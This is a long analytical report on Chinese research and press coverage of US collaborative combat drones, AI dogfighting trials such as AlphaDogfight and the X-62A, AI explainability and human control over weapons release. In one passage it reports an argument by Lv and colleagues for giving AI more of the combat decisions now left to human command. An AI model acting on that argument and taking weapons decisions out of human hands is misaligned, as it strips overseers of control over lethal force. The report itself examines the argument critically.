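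The same reason appeared in the Chinese press. Chen Yang (2025), writing in the Chinese edition of *Global Times*, relayed figures showing that the Air Force needed 1,558 fighters and had 1,271. Among specialists, Yang and Zhang conclude that CCA will help give American air forces an advantage in both "quality and quantity". In their abstract, though, Zhao and colleagues mention low cost only as a forecast about where teaming is heading, and they do not mention the shrinking American fleet.

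This difference affects what a defender should do. If the United States is buying CCA to get through air defenses, a missile that reliably hits the drones defeats that purpose. If it is buying CCA for numbers, a drone that draws a missile away from an F-22 has already served part of its purpose, and the defender has to consider how many missiles it can spare for drones. The United States is probably buying CCA for both reasons. Zhao and colleagues credit weapons like those their own institute develops with forcing the Americans to change course. Their explanation may still be right, but the institute's work may help explain why they put it first.

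### Ten years, two years or 556 days

Guo and colleagues write that CCA took more than ten years of continuous development to get from a concept to flying prototypes. They say the work sped up markedly in the last two years, and that the program is now entering intensive flight tests on the way to service.

The Air Force gives a shorter figure. When the YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, the Air Force Test Center said the flight came "less than two years from program launch". The two figures are compatible because they start from different points. Guo and colleagues appear to include the research that came before CCA, as CSIS does when it counts six precursor projects over ten years. The longer figure is more useful to a Chinese planner estimating how long it would take to build something similar, because CCA began with autonomy software that Skyborg and other projects had already flown.

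*美最新无人战斗机首飞* (2025) ("America's newest uncrewed fighters make their first flights"), an article in a Chongqing newspaper, gives a third and even shorter figure, saying that the YFQ-44A went from a fresh design to its first flight in only 556 days. It dates the announcement of that flight to October 31, 2025, which is 556 days after April 23, 2024, the day before the Air Force announced the CCA awards. The count therefore seems to start with the contract rather than the beginning of design work, since Anduril must already have had a design for the Air Force to choose.

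Yang and Zhang describe the program's later stages in terms of "increments", the American practice of buying a first batch, learning from it and then ordering a different one. This is more practical than treating the history as a single progression from concept to combat unit. Under this approach, a fairly modest first aircraft is not necessarily a failure, and a defender can see why it would be risky to design a missile around the first batch alone.

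### Which technologies they single out

Guo and colleagues chose modularity, swarm collaboration, autonomous decision-making and autonomous control as their technical keywords. Autonomous control keeps the aircraft stable, on its route and clear of the other aircraft in the formation. Autonomous decision-making determines what the drone should do there, for example whether to fly ahead and switch on its radar or stay back and listen. A drone could be excellent at control but poor at decision-making, and most of the early Skyborg flights demonstrated only control.

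The American reference architecture also separates mission software from flight software. "Modularity" might refer to this separation, to exchangeable sensors and weapons, or to both.

"Swarm collaboration" fits CCA less well. In English, a swarm usually means a large number of cheap drones that coordinate among themselves. According to the Chongqing newspaper, the original American plan was for about 1,000 CCA, two for each crewed fighter, with 400 for the future fighter and 600 for upgraded F-35As. The Chinese word, 集群, can also simply mean a group, so the difference may come from the translation. An English reader of the abstract could still expect many more than two drones beside an F-35.

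Yang and Zhang instead pick out a common architecture and AI as the key technologies. They note, consistent with the American record, that the Air Force is developing the aircraft and its systems on two parallel tracks. They also highlight a support plan they call "flyable storage" (可飞行贮存). Air forces fly crewed fighters frequently in peacetime, largely to keep pilots in practice. Software doesn't need that practice, so a service could keep many of its drones in storage, ready to fly, and save much of the fuel, maintenance and wear.

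This turned out to be a good reading of American intentions. In May 2025, months after the paper came out, the Air Force Test Center announced that Beale Air Force Base in California was the preferred home for a CCA "aircraft readiness unit". Analysts who looked only at airframes and algorithms would have missed much of what might make the drones cheap.

Researchers who write about teaming in general put less weight on the aircraft. Zhang Honghong and colleagues (2024) list the key technologies as detection and situational awareness, mission planning, command decisions, formation control and the evaluation of effectiveness. Nearly all concern how the formation gathers information and makes decisions. Evaluation is needed to determine whether a fighter with two drones does better than, for example, two fighters.

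### What they expect to happen next

Zhao and colleagues forecast that teaming will become stronger in confrontations between whole systems, have a more resilient architecture, and produce combat power more cheaply and quickly. "System" translates 体系, a common term in Chinese military writing for everything that fights together: aircraft, radars, satellites, missiles and the links between them. A resilient system keeps working after it loses some of its parts. For example, if an enemy shoots down the drone tracking a target, another aircraft takes over. The paper's English abstract uses "flexibility" instead of "resilience", which loses most of this meaning.

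The *Overview of the development of foreign military UAV systems and technology*, a Chinese review of the year 2023, gives a very similar list: smarter systems, closer teamwork and cheaper platforms. The agreement is weak evidence that either forecast is right, since both could have come from American statements of what the Pentagon wants. The forecasts in the two abstracts also include no dates or quantities, so they would be hard to prove wrong.

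The forecast on cost is the easiest to test, and the evidence is mixed. According to the American reporting that Chen Yang relayed, the Air Force intended to keep the price of the first CCA between a quarter and a third of an F-35's, or $20.5 million to $27.5 million. But according to the same reporting, the designs for the second increment were expected to be more capable and more expensive. This does not necessarily contradict Zhao and colleagues, who predict a lower cost for the combat power of the whole system. A more expensive drone could still lower that cost if it replaced enough crewed aircraft.

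### Yu's five scenarios for getting through an air defense

Yu and colleagues set their analysis within penetrating counterair, the same American concept that Wang used. Their abstract lists five scenarios without defining them. The first three have fairly settled meanings. The other two, "soft" and "hard" penetration, are looser terms that usually mean slipping past a defense and breaking it, respectively.

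| Scenario | What the drone would probably do | What the defender would face |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Fly ahead, find aircraft and radars, and send their positions back | A crewed fighter that can keep its own radar off and stay hidden |
| Electronic countermeasures | Jam radars and radio links, or feed them false signals | Missing tracks, false tracks, or both |
| Distributed killing | Carry some of the formation's missiles and fire at targets that another aircraft has found | Shots from a direction where the defender saw no fighter |
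| Soft penetration | Use stealth, jamming or decoys to get the formation past the defenses | Working radars and missiles with nothing reliable to shoot at |
| Hard penetration | Destroy radars, launchers or fighters to open a corridor | A gap that other aircraft can use |

The scenarios overlap, and in a real attack they would probably follow one another. A drone flying ahead of an F-22 might first locate an air-defense radar. A second drone would jam the radar while the formation moves closer, which already counts as soft penetration. If the jamming failed, a third drone would attack the radar with a missile. The defender would then have minutes to decide whether the contacts on its screens are fighters, drones or false returns.

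Some of this closely resembles the roles DSIAC described for Skyborg. The 2026 AIM-120 shots, taken only against digital targets, were early steps toward distributed killing. There is less public evidence for hard penetration by CCA, since neither test involved an air-to-ground weapon.

Authors seem to emphasize different missions depending on where they work. *Research on Cooperative Operation of the U.S. Manned Fighter and UAV* (Liu and Wang, 2023), written at the graduate school of the PLA Army's artillery and air-defense academy, studies American exercises, and the first form of cooperation it lists is a deep strike by fighters and bombers. Yang and Zhang, who work at the aircraft manufacturer, list reconnaissance, strikes on surface targets and operations in the electromagnetic spectrum among the main uses of CCA. Their list omits air combat, for which the Air Force tested its first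 CCA missile, but it ends with "etc.," and elsewhere in the abstract they write that CCA will change future air combat.

Penetration may also be too narrow a way to view the future of CCA. Malandrino, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, argues in *To Counter China, America's Next CCA Needs a Different Mission* (2026) that fighter firepower alone will not win even temporary control of the air in a war with China. Malandrino points to the radar planes and tankers that fighters depend on for information and fuel. Fighting over those aircraft could take place far from the defended coastline that a penetrating force has to cross, and none of Yu's five headings specifically covers it.

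### Plans that turn into accomplished facts

The surveys' descriptions of what the Air Force is trying to do match American documents reasonably well, but their descriptions of how much it has done so far are less reliable.

Guo and colleagues write in the English abstract of their paper, published in the journal's second issue of 2026, that CCA is equipped with air-to-air and air-to-ground missiles. Air Force Materiel Command announced the first live shot, by a YFQ-44A, on July 15 of that year. Guo and colleagues were therefore right that CCA would carry air-to-air missiles, but they described planned equipment as if it were already in place.

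They also write that CCA "is being commissioned as equipment and forming combat capability", though the original Chinese may have been more cautious than this translation. The program is moving quickly through its tests but does not yet amount to a force with combat capability. In 2025, Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the Air Force expected its first CCA in 2029. In August 2026, the service was still evaluating prototypes of a portable ground station from which its people might eventually command the drones. A production contract for the FQ-42A followed, according to the news digest of the AIAA, the American society of aerospace engineers. The digest also carried reports that a YFQ-42A had crashed in the California desert shortly after takeoff, and that General Atomics resumed flights about a month later after safety and software upgrades.

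Another paper contains a similar slip, which translation cannot explain because it appears in the original Chinese. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation*, Lv, Ran and Wang (2024) write that the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American drone that first flew in 2019, developed in May 2023 into an electronic warfare platform for the F-35. They cite an American news article, but its headline is that Marine Corps Valkyries "will be" such platforms, so the paper reports a plan as an achievement.

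The speed of the program can also make a survey out of date. Yang and Zhang compared the two competing CCA designs as they stood in 2024, and took General Atomics' entry to be the XQ-67A, an existing experimental drone. The company's CCA prototype received its own designation, YFQ-42A, in March 2025. The comparison was reasonable when they made it, but the YFQ-42A is a different aircraft, so their figures for the XQ-67A don't apply to it.

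Each of these slips makes the American program look further along than it was. Three papers are too few to show a general bias, and a researcher in any country could make the same mistakes when summarizing press releases.

### How *Global Times* covered the first flights

Newspaper coverage of the 2025 first flights was more skeptical than the surveys. Chen Yang's article, published on November 5, a few days after the YFQ-44A first flew, opens with the American boast of "unprecedented" development speed. Within a few lines, it adds that according to some American reports, the drones can only assist crewed fighters, not replace them.

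The account of the flights is detailed and largely fair. Chen Yang quotes Anduril at length on its "semi-autonomous" flight, in which the aircraft managed its own controls and throttle and could return to land at the push of a button while an operator watched. The article contrasts this with General Atomics' more cautious decision to fly the YFQ-42A from a ground station first. It does not mention that "semi-autonomous" here describes how the aircraft flies, while in Directive 3000.09 the word describes who selects a weapon's targets.

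The *Global Times* article takes nearly all its doubts from foreign sources and quotes no named Chinese expert. Much of the criticism came through *Asia Times*, a Hong Kong outlet that had summarized two American reports. One was an April 2025 CSBA study. As relayed, it found that designers had kept CCA affordable by optimizing it for quick strikes or long reconnaissance, so it would do poorly at other tasks, and that flying it intensively would create serious fuel and maintenance problems. It also estimated that a major war could destroy 500 CCA within weeks unless the United States bought enough of them or invested in more survivable types.

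The other report came from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025). The Chinese version lists its concerns about immature autonomy, pilots' trust in the machines, AI "hallucinations", delays and ethics. The original also found that progress in drones had "not removed the need to keep a human-in-the-loop". Chen Yang's summary does not give Chinese readers this direct American statement about human control, though the article mentions that Lockheed Martin's proposed Vectis drone would fire on human command. The omission may have originated at *Asia Times*.

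Unnamed analysts also thought that the two prototypes were too small, had crude stealth features and fell well short of the needs of air combat. They suggested that the Air Force might be using them as technology demonstrators and might never buy them in large numbers. This prediction is now out of date because the Air Force has ordered both types into production.

However, CSBA's estimate looks more serious given the plan to field 500 CCA by 2032, which DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) also reports. A major war that destroyed 500 of the drones within weeks would eliminate a force of that size.

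CCA is meant to assist crewed fighters, so it is strange to present the conclusion that it can only assist them as a doubt about the program. A *Global Times* reader could easily mistake the program's basic design for an American admission of failure. Yang and Zhang had already told Chinese specialists that CCA exists to make crewed aircraft more effective. CNA found that both Chinese and American planners expect advanced crewed fighters to be at the center of future air combat.

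### What happened when other outlets repeated the story

Six days later the Chongqing newspaper ran a full page on the flights. It cited *Global Times* for the news, repeated the CSBA passage almost word for word, and credited other Chinese news sites for its material. At least two other publications had already repeated the American estimate of 500 losses.

The assessment had also become harsher. The Chongqing page describes the two drones as products of American "technological anxiety" and cost compromises, and says they were pushed into service before they were ready. Part of its technical criticism is sound, including that the missiles under the YFQ-44A's wings make it less stealthy.

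Its figures for the YFQ-42A can't be right. The page gives a length of 4.5 meters, a maximum takeoff weight of 1,200 kilograms, 600 liters of fuel and an endurance of 36 hours. Flying for 36 hours on 600 liters means burning less than 17 liters an hour, which is low even for a small propeller-driven trainer and far too low for a jet of this kind. According to the same paragraph, the drone carries two AIM-120 missiles in an internal bay. An AIM-120 is about 3.7 meters long, which would leave less than a meter for everything in front of and behind the bay.

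The page also cites a 2023 US Air Force survey in which only 42 percent of pilots were willing to let AI direct a CCA attack with full authority. It doesn't identify where the survey was published, and given the endurance figure, it would be unwise to rely on this number without finding the original.

Zhang Pu and Chai Shuiping (2025) were less dismissive in a later explainer for general readers on the *Global Times* website. They graded the world's collaborative combat drones on a five-level scale borrowed from self-driving cars. They judged that most countries' drones are at the two lowest levels, where the machine can process data, take off and land by itself, but still depends heavily on people. A few drones from leading military powers have reached the third and fourth levels, and no country has reached the fifth.

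## What do Chinese researchers conclude from American trials of AI pilots?

Chinese engineers who build air-combat AI mostly accept that software can outfly a person at close range. They are more troubled that the software cannot show a pilot why it made a particular move. The American trial they cite most readily is a simulated contest from August 2020. The Chinese *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* published an analysis of the program behind it before the final.

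### Five wins in a simulator

DARPA held AlphaDogfight to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), its program of AI dogfights. Eight teams entered, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final. They ranged from Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, a small Maryland contractor. Their programs flew simulated F-16s against one another. Heron's program, Falco, won the contest and then won all five fights against an Air Force pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the service's weapons instructor course.

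*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that the simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. The program controlled the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. No human could take over from it, and none needed to, because the flights were simulated.

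There was no gun either. A program did damage by keeping its aircraft's nose pointed within one degree of the other aircraft at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Damage per second was twice as high at 1,000 feet as at 2,000. An aircraft lost when its "health" reached zero or it dropped below 1,000 feet.

This scoring rule left out the decision to fire, so Falco never had to learn when to do it. *DARPA*, Aviation Week's report on the final, quotes Falco's lead developer as saying that training data for that decision was "really sparse". The 5–0 result is therefore good evidence about flying and aiming, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a machine can be trusted to release a weapon.

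The other caveats involve advantages for both sides. Perfect information helped Falco, which never lost sight of its opponent and could aim precisely. Banger had habits from peacetime training, where pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take shots from nearly head-on. Falco ignored those limits, and Banger said that Falco exploited a human's reluctance to do the same. But those limits would not apply in a war, so this advantage might be real. The simulator helped Banger by removing the g-forces of hard turns.

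Falco could not learn during the match, but the pilot, Banger, could. In the last fight Banger descended toward the minimum altitude. Earlier versions of Falco had flown too low in almost half of their defensive situations, but Heron had fixed the fault by then. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran ACE, told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" and that pilots never trust simulation alone.

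### How the runner-up chose its maneuvers

The AlphaDogfight paper that Chinese aircraft designers cite describes in detail the method behind Lockheed Martin's program, which came second. Wang, the Chengdu fighter designer, lists it just ahead of a paper on AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go. The list does not show what Wang thought of either paper.

The method is hierarchical reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually shifts toward actions that bring higher rewards. This works badly at first in a dogfight, because an untrained program almost never points its aircraft's nose at the opponent and so receives almost no rewards to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards, designed with advice from fighter pilots, for steps such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties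 for flying too low or letting the opponent take aim.

They then trained three policies, meaning networks that turn the current situation into control movements. One tried to reach the "control zone" behind the enemy's tail, where the enemy cannot shake off its pursuer. The other two would attack from any direction, including head-on. The aggressive shooter went for close, damaging shots even if they left it exposed, while the conservative shooter tended to keep a scoring position even when it scored little. Each policy took up to a month to train and could fly a whole fight, moving the controls 50 times a second.

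Next, the engineers froze all three and trained a fourth network, the selector, above them. The selector chose which of the three should fly ten times a second. Its own reward was close to the contest's scoring rule, so it learned, for example, when to stop maneuvering for position and start shooting. It trained first against easy scripted opponents. Once it was winning more than it lost, the engineers added harder ones, including earlier versions of itself.

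The selector did better than any single policy, but it could still be beaten. The version that Lockheed entered won 62 and lost 26 of 100 test fights against the conservative shooter flying alone. It lost the tournament final to Falco, then beat the human pilot 5–0, as Falco did.

The engineers also found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million on different graphics processors. These differences built up over thousands of control movements and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Rounding the numbers solved this in the simulator, but a real aircraft differs from its simulation by much more than one part in a million.

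### AI at the controls of a real F-16

ACE moved to a real aircraft in December 2022, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. On the first AI flights, the adversaries and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong (DARPA, 2023). The team met no major problems but found some differences from the simulator.

The simulations also had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers added them before the dogfights. In the fall of 2023, after 21 other missions, the X-62A fought F-16s flown by human pilots. It flew defensively at first and then attacked, and the aircraft were often within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in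 Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first fights between an AI-flown and a human-flown F-16.

The safety pilots could switch the AI off independently, and Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reported that they never had to during the dogfights. This is evidence of the AI's safety more than of its skill. The AI had consistently beaten people in simulation, but DARPA classified the outcome of the first real fights. The magazine's account also doesn't explain how the AI got its opponent's position. This matters because a position sent over a data link would be much easier to use than one the aircraft had to find with its own sensors.

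*An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024), an Associated Press report, describes a May 2024 flight in which Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A against a human-flown jet. Kendall called the match "roughly an even fight". His impression as a passenger on one flight is much less favorable to the AI than its 5–0 win.

The Air Force Research Laboratory also had AI software fly an uncrewed jet, an XQ-58A Valkyrie, for three hours over Florida in July 2023. Because no pilot was aboard to take over, the laboratory relied on several layers of safety measures. It said the software was given a tactical problem to solve in flight, but mentioned no human opponent or weapon.

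American trials of AI pilots used no real missiles until 2026, when CCA prototypes fired them at digital targets. No public account shows that the software chose those targets. The Chinese papers discussed below were all submitted to journals before those shots.

### A Chinese dogfight, and a claim about kings

Engineers at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a PLA institute in Sichuan, drew the boldest Chinese conclusion. In a paper published on February 27, 2023, they wrote that an era of air combat with AI as "king" was "already on the horizon". They added that aircraft that make their own decisions "can completely outperform humans in terms of reaction speed", and that a machine does not black out in a tight turn or fear injury.

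The researchers' evidence included their own dogfight, which the South China Morning Post describes in *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*. An AI flew one small fixed-wing drone, and a person on the ground flew another by remote control. The human pilot dived to lure the AI into hitting the ground, then suddenly changed speed and course to make it overshoot. The team stopped the fight after about 90 seconds because the human could not get away. The article does not mention any weapons.

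The Chinese team tested its AI against a real aircraft before the Americans did. It submitted its paper in October 2022, when the American AI was still fighting simulated opponents and about a year before the X-62A fought a human-flown F-16. But the Chinese test used small drones, and a pilot on the ground can't look over a shoulder or feel the aircraft start to slip, so the result probably overstates the AI's ability more than the F-16 flights do. The AI also used data from sensors aboard the drone or on the ground. If the ground station supplied the opponent's position, the AI had some of the same help as Falco.

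The newspaper names the team's leader as Huang Juntao, probably meaning Huang Jiangtao, who publishes on the same subject from the same center. According to EurAsian Times' *Drones Dogfight, As China’s AI-Controlled UAV Outsmarts, Outflanks Human-Operated UAV*, Huang's team claimed similar victories in simulation within a year of Falco's in the American contest, using a fraction of the computing power. The claim is hard to assess because the Chinese program did not fight Falco or Banger, and a program can need less training simply because it faces an easier opponent.

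The South China Morning Post also reports that the AI's decision-making doesn't depend on the airframe and so could work in almost any PLA fighter. Lockheed's trouble with graphics processors gives reason to doubt this, because if a rounding difference can turn a win into a loss, moving the same network from a small drone to a J-20 would presumably take a lot of retraining and testing.

Huang's team cautioned that real flight is much harder than simulation, because a small aircraft carries limited computing power and a crash is dangerous and expensive. It also found hardly any reports of anyone putting the technology into practice. The team defended the interest in dogfights by predicting that stealth and jamming will push 25 to 40 percent of future air combat to close range. If that forecast is too high, winning dogfights matters less, though some of what engineers learn about trusting an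 AI would still be useful.

Other Chinese researchers are similarly confident in AI pilots' abilities, but don't say how much of that confidence comes from American trials. Piao, Yang and colleagues (2024) write in the abstract of *Discovering Expert-Level Air Combat Knowledge via Deep Excitatory-Inhibitory Factorized Reinforcement Learning* that earlier research had shown abilities beyond the human level, but had left some difficulties unresolved. Observers in Beijing were more cautious about the X-62A. Amber Wang reports in *China urged to watch out as US chases AI-driven F-16 fighter jets* that they expected its quick reactions to give the United States an edge, but thought such aircraft might be years away from combat. Their comments appeared in a Hong Kong newspaper and are not a PLA assessment.

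*Autonomous decision-making in close-range game under imperfect information for unmanned aerial vehicles*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), including Huang Jiangtao, cites the Lockheed paper but removes the perfect information that Lockheed's program had. The simulated drone has to predict where the target will go from incomplete data. The researchers do not criticize AlphaDogfight in the abstract, but their decision to work on one of its largest simplifications may suggest they think it made the task too easy for the AI. Their own simulation is simpler in another way, because its aircraft has three degrees of freedom where AlphaDogfight's F-16 had six. Roughly, a three-degree model tracks the aircraft's path as if it were a point and leaves out much of how a real airframe pitches, rolls and yaws.

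Lv and colleagues argue most clearly for handing more decisions to machines. They write that teaming which depends on central human command and human decision-making struggles to get good results on a fast-changing battlefield, and they call for much more AI. Their review never mentions AlphaDogfight, ACE or the X-62A, so it is not evidence of what Chinese researchers concluded from the American trials, although its argument is consistent with the results. DARPA's managers drew a different lesson in 2020. They wanted the AI to fly the aircraft so that the pilot could manage the battle, which they thought machines were still a long way from being able to do.

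### The black box

A deep neural network turns inputs into actions through millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a reason a pilot would recognize. Chinese specialists raised this problem early. *A survey of air combat artificial intelligence* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author works for AVIC, lists interpretability among the open issues, along with uncertainty, safety, coordination and the difficulty of transferring skills to new settings.

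Chinese researchers have continued to make this complaint. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), writing in the Chinese journal *Acta Electronica Sinica*, say that AI could surpass human experts, but that learned policies are hard to interpret and handle unfamiliar situations poorly. Lian, Li and colleagues (2025), in a paper on air combat by teams of drones, find that it is hard to tell why networks that go directly from sensor data to action make a given decision. One of their co-authors is from Wang's institute in Chengdu, so the concern extends beyond universities.

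Lv and colleagues ask for explainability in cooperative perception, where the aircraft combine their sensor data and recognize targets, but not in weapons release. Their own contribution concerns how to train a network that has to reproduce some data b as the product of a matrix A and a list of numbers x, most of which should be zero. Ordinary training adjusts A and x as if they were independent. But the correction to each column of A is multiplied by the matching number in x, so a column stops being updated wherever that number is zero.

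Their method accounts for the link between A and x, which they say clarifies cause and effect in training. They tested it on image-type networks and on model compression, and leave its use in crewed-uncrewed perception to future work. The method may well produce a better target recognizer, but it would not tell a pilot why the drone classifies a particular radar contact as hostile.

A group at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an has gone further toward explaining individual decisions. Inquirer Tech's *Chinese air combat AI can explain its actions* describes a system by Zhang Dong, an associate professor there, that models the AI's intentions and estimates how important each decision was. An experienced pilot can then find the AI's mistakes, and engineers adjust the training so the AI avoids them.

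The best-known Chinese contrast with the American approach concerns this system. In *Breaking the black box*, Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post presents it as an answer to a problem in the US Air Force's AI project. At least in the article's opening, the contrast is Chen's, not Zhang's. Chen also concedes that it is unclear whether the Americans have solved the same problem, and that they began flight tests of air-combat AI earlier. The two programs are difficult to rank because the Chinese one is explainable but has fought only in simulation, while the American one is opaque but has flown an F-16.

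The American method was also partly transparent. Because Lockheed's selector picked among three policies with known purposes, its engineers could plot which one was flying at each moment of a fight. A pilot would immediately understand "It has switched to the aggressive shooter," but that explanation is crude and leaves out why the selector switched. *Application of self-play reinforcement learning and explainable decision tree* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that a person can follow from top to bottom. Short trees are readable, but one large enough to capture a dogfight may not be.

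### Could an explanation help a pilot with seconds to decide?

Zhang's group has since applied its approach to mixed formations in *A Manned/Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Cooperative Interpretable Method for Intelligent Air Combat* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The stated aim is to help the pilot understand the drone. The method starts from a recorded segment of the drone's flight path. A dynamic Bayesian network, which updates the probability of each possible intention as events unfold, locates the key decisions. The researchers then use Shapley values, a tool from game theory for dividing credit, to measure how much each input contributed to those decisions.

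For example, suppose the network's score for attacking is 0 with no inputs, 0.2 with only the range, 0.4 with only the angle to the target, and 0.9 with both. Adding the range first raises the score by 0.2, and adding it second raises it by 0.5, so the range's Shapley value is the average, 0.35. The same method gives the angle 0.55, and the two values add up to the full 0.9. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so engineers usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

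Xiong and colleagues checked their explanations by removing inputs in simulation and observing how the network behaved, which is a sensible way to test whether an explanation matches the network. They also rebuilt the network's inputs and report that this made the network easier to interpret without worsening its performance. The abstract mentions no tests with pilots or time limits, so it offers no evidence that the explanations would help pilots make better decisions.

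In a gun fight, a pilot would hardly have time to read a display such as "range 0.35, angle 0.55", let alone judge it. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second cross AlphaDogfight's entire firing range in two and a half seconds. Long-range missile shots allow more time, perhaps enough to read one or two facts.

Even then, these may be the wrong facts. Suppose a drone requests an F-22 pilot's permission to fire at an aircraft that is really a friendly jet with a faulty transponder. The explanation might correctly list range, angle and closing speed as the inputs the network relied on, and the pilot would still not know that the target was friendly. Shapley values show which inputs influenced the network's output, but not whether those inputs were right. To approve a shot, the pilot probably needs to know how the drone identified the target, how certain that identification is, and whether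 another sensor confirms it. A clear explanation could even do harm by making a mistaken request look well founded.

The method looks more useful on the ground. After a training flight, a pilot could review the drone's key decisions and might find that it tends to ignore a second enemy when the first is close. Engineers could correct that, and until they did, the pilot would know when to distrust the drone. Inquirer Tech describes a similar use. These reviews would also help the pilot on later flights, because deciding quickly whether to trust a wingman depends heavily on experience with it.

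So far the Americans have tried to build trust mainly through such experience. The Test Pilot School helped measure how far pilots trust the AI to handle a dogfight, and Banger came to trust Falco's aim, but only its aim, after losing to it five times with no explanation of its moves. Researchers in either country could test the value of explanations fairly cheaply by asking pilots in a simulator to approve or refuse a drone's shots within five seconds. Half the pilots would get explanations, and some of the targets would be friendly aircraft. The researchers could then compare how many friendly aircraft each group shot down.

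## How do Chinese authors read American human control over weapons release?

Chinese specialists have published a lot about what American wingman drones can do, but almost nothing in open sources about who gives the order to fire. Searches in Chinese for the American directive (国防部指令3000.09) and for weapons-release authority (武器发射授权) found no passage by a PLA author. This is weak evidence that PLA authors ignore the subject, because most of the main papers are openly available only as abstracts, which leave little room for another country's weapons policy. The full texts may discuss it. The open sources are too limited to support a confident description of "the Chinese view" of American human control.

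谭's Xinhua report on the UN weapons talks mentions the directive's delayed revision but does not interpret what the directive requires.

### The few passages on who fires

Guo and colleagues list "autonomous decision-making" among their keywords, but their abstract doesn't support the conclusion that the drone decides when to shoot. They say they will explain the technologies for autonomous flight, and the keyword could cover flight decisions such as turning away from a radar without human approval.

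The clearest division of labor between human and aircraft in a mainland Chinese text appears in Chen Yang's *Global Times* newspaper article on the 2025 first flights. Chen Yang relays a description of Vectis, Lockheed Martin's proposed wingman, from the head of the company's Skunk Works. Vectis would find and track airborne threats by itself, then fire an air-to-air missile "on human command" (根据人工指令). Chen Yang gives no reason for requiring a human command, such as American policy, the customer's wishes or the limits of the software.

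The same article repeats Anduril's claim that the YFQ-44A's software can identify targets and direct combat by itself (自主识别目标并指挥作战). The verb translated here as "direct", 指挥, is the ordinary Chinese word for what a commander does. Chinese readers therefore learned that one American drone waits for an order, while the YFQ-44A seems to give orders itself. This difference may come entirely from the two companies' marketing, and Chen Yang doesn't comment on it.

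Specialists write less about weapons release. In their 2024 review of crewed-uncrewed teaming, Zhang Honghong and colleagues list 19 test projects, 16 of them purely American. Their one-line entry for Skyborg gives its purpose as verifying autonomous teamwork and a flawless response to commands from the air or the ground. As described, the drone obeys people, but "commands" could mean anything from turning to firing, and those that AFRL described in the early Skyborg flights concerned navigation. None of the 19 entries identifies who approves a shot, although one covers a 2021 American exercise that assessed targeting and missile strikes.

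### "On the loop" can mean two opposite things

Chen and Stewart's review for the China Aerospace Studies Institute reproduces one PLA text that deals directly with firing, a classification of drones by the role a person plays. It covers drones in general and does not assess American ones. In this classification, a drone with a human on the loop acts on preset instructions but needs human intervention for a kinetic strike, meaning an attack with a missile, bomb or other physical weapon.

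This is not what "on the loop" usually means in American discussions of Directive 3000.09, where the drone attacks unless its supervisor stops it.

| Term | PLA meaning | Nearest category in the directive | How a missile shot could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop (人在环中) | A person must act before the drone takes the step in question | Semi-autonomous | Under the directive, the drone may time its own shots once an operator has selected the target or target group |
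| Human on the loop (人在环上) | The drone follows preset instructions, but a kinetic strike needs human intervention | Operator-supervised autonomous by name, semi-autonomous in practice | If the pilot does nothing, the drone holds its fire in the PLA version and shoots in the American one |
| Human outside the loop (人在环外) | The drone works from its understanding of the commander's intent, and nobody steps in | Autonomous, without supervision | The American category depends on who selects the target, not on how general the drone's orders are |

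A Chinese engineer who writes that CCA keeps a person 人在环上 may therefore mean that the pilot still has to approve a missile launch. The correct translation is "human on the loop", but an American reader would probably take that to mean the opposite, that the drone fires unless someone stops it. Readers can avoid this misunderstanding by checking whether the drone fires if the pilot does nothing, instead of relying on the label.

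The word "intervention" is also vague. It could mean approving each missile launch, or selecting a group of target aircraft once and letting the drone fire on them. The person intervening could be a pilot flying nearby or a commander on the ground.

The two schemes do agree in placing fewer restrictions on non-kinetic force. The PLA classification requires a person only for kinetic strikes, so a drone could presumably jam a radar on its preset instructions. The American directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

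Some American authors use "on the loop" in much the same way as the PLA, so it would be unfair to call the PLA definition a misreading of American usage. Deptula, Penney and Olsen (2022) write in *Beyond Pixie Dust*, an *Air Force Magazine* article that a Taiwanese military journal translated into Chinese, that autonomous wingmen would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", but that the human flight lead or mission commander would keep the power to confirm and permit any use of weapons. Deptula heads the Mitchell Institute and Penney works there. Chinese specialists on wingmen read the institute's work, but there is no evidence that the PLA took its definition from Deptula and his co-authors.

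American officials have also misstated their own policy. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones at the Pentagon, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. CSIS replied that Pelini was "simply wrong". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was still correcting Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders who cited this requirement, which doesn't exist.

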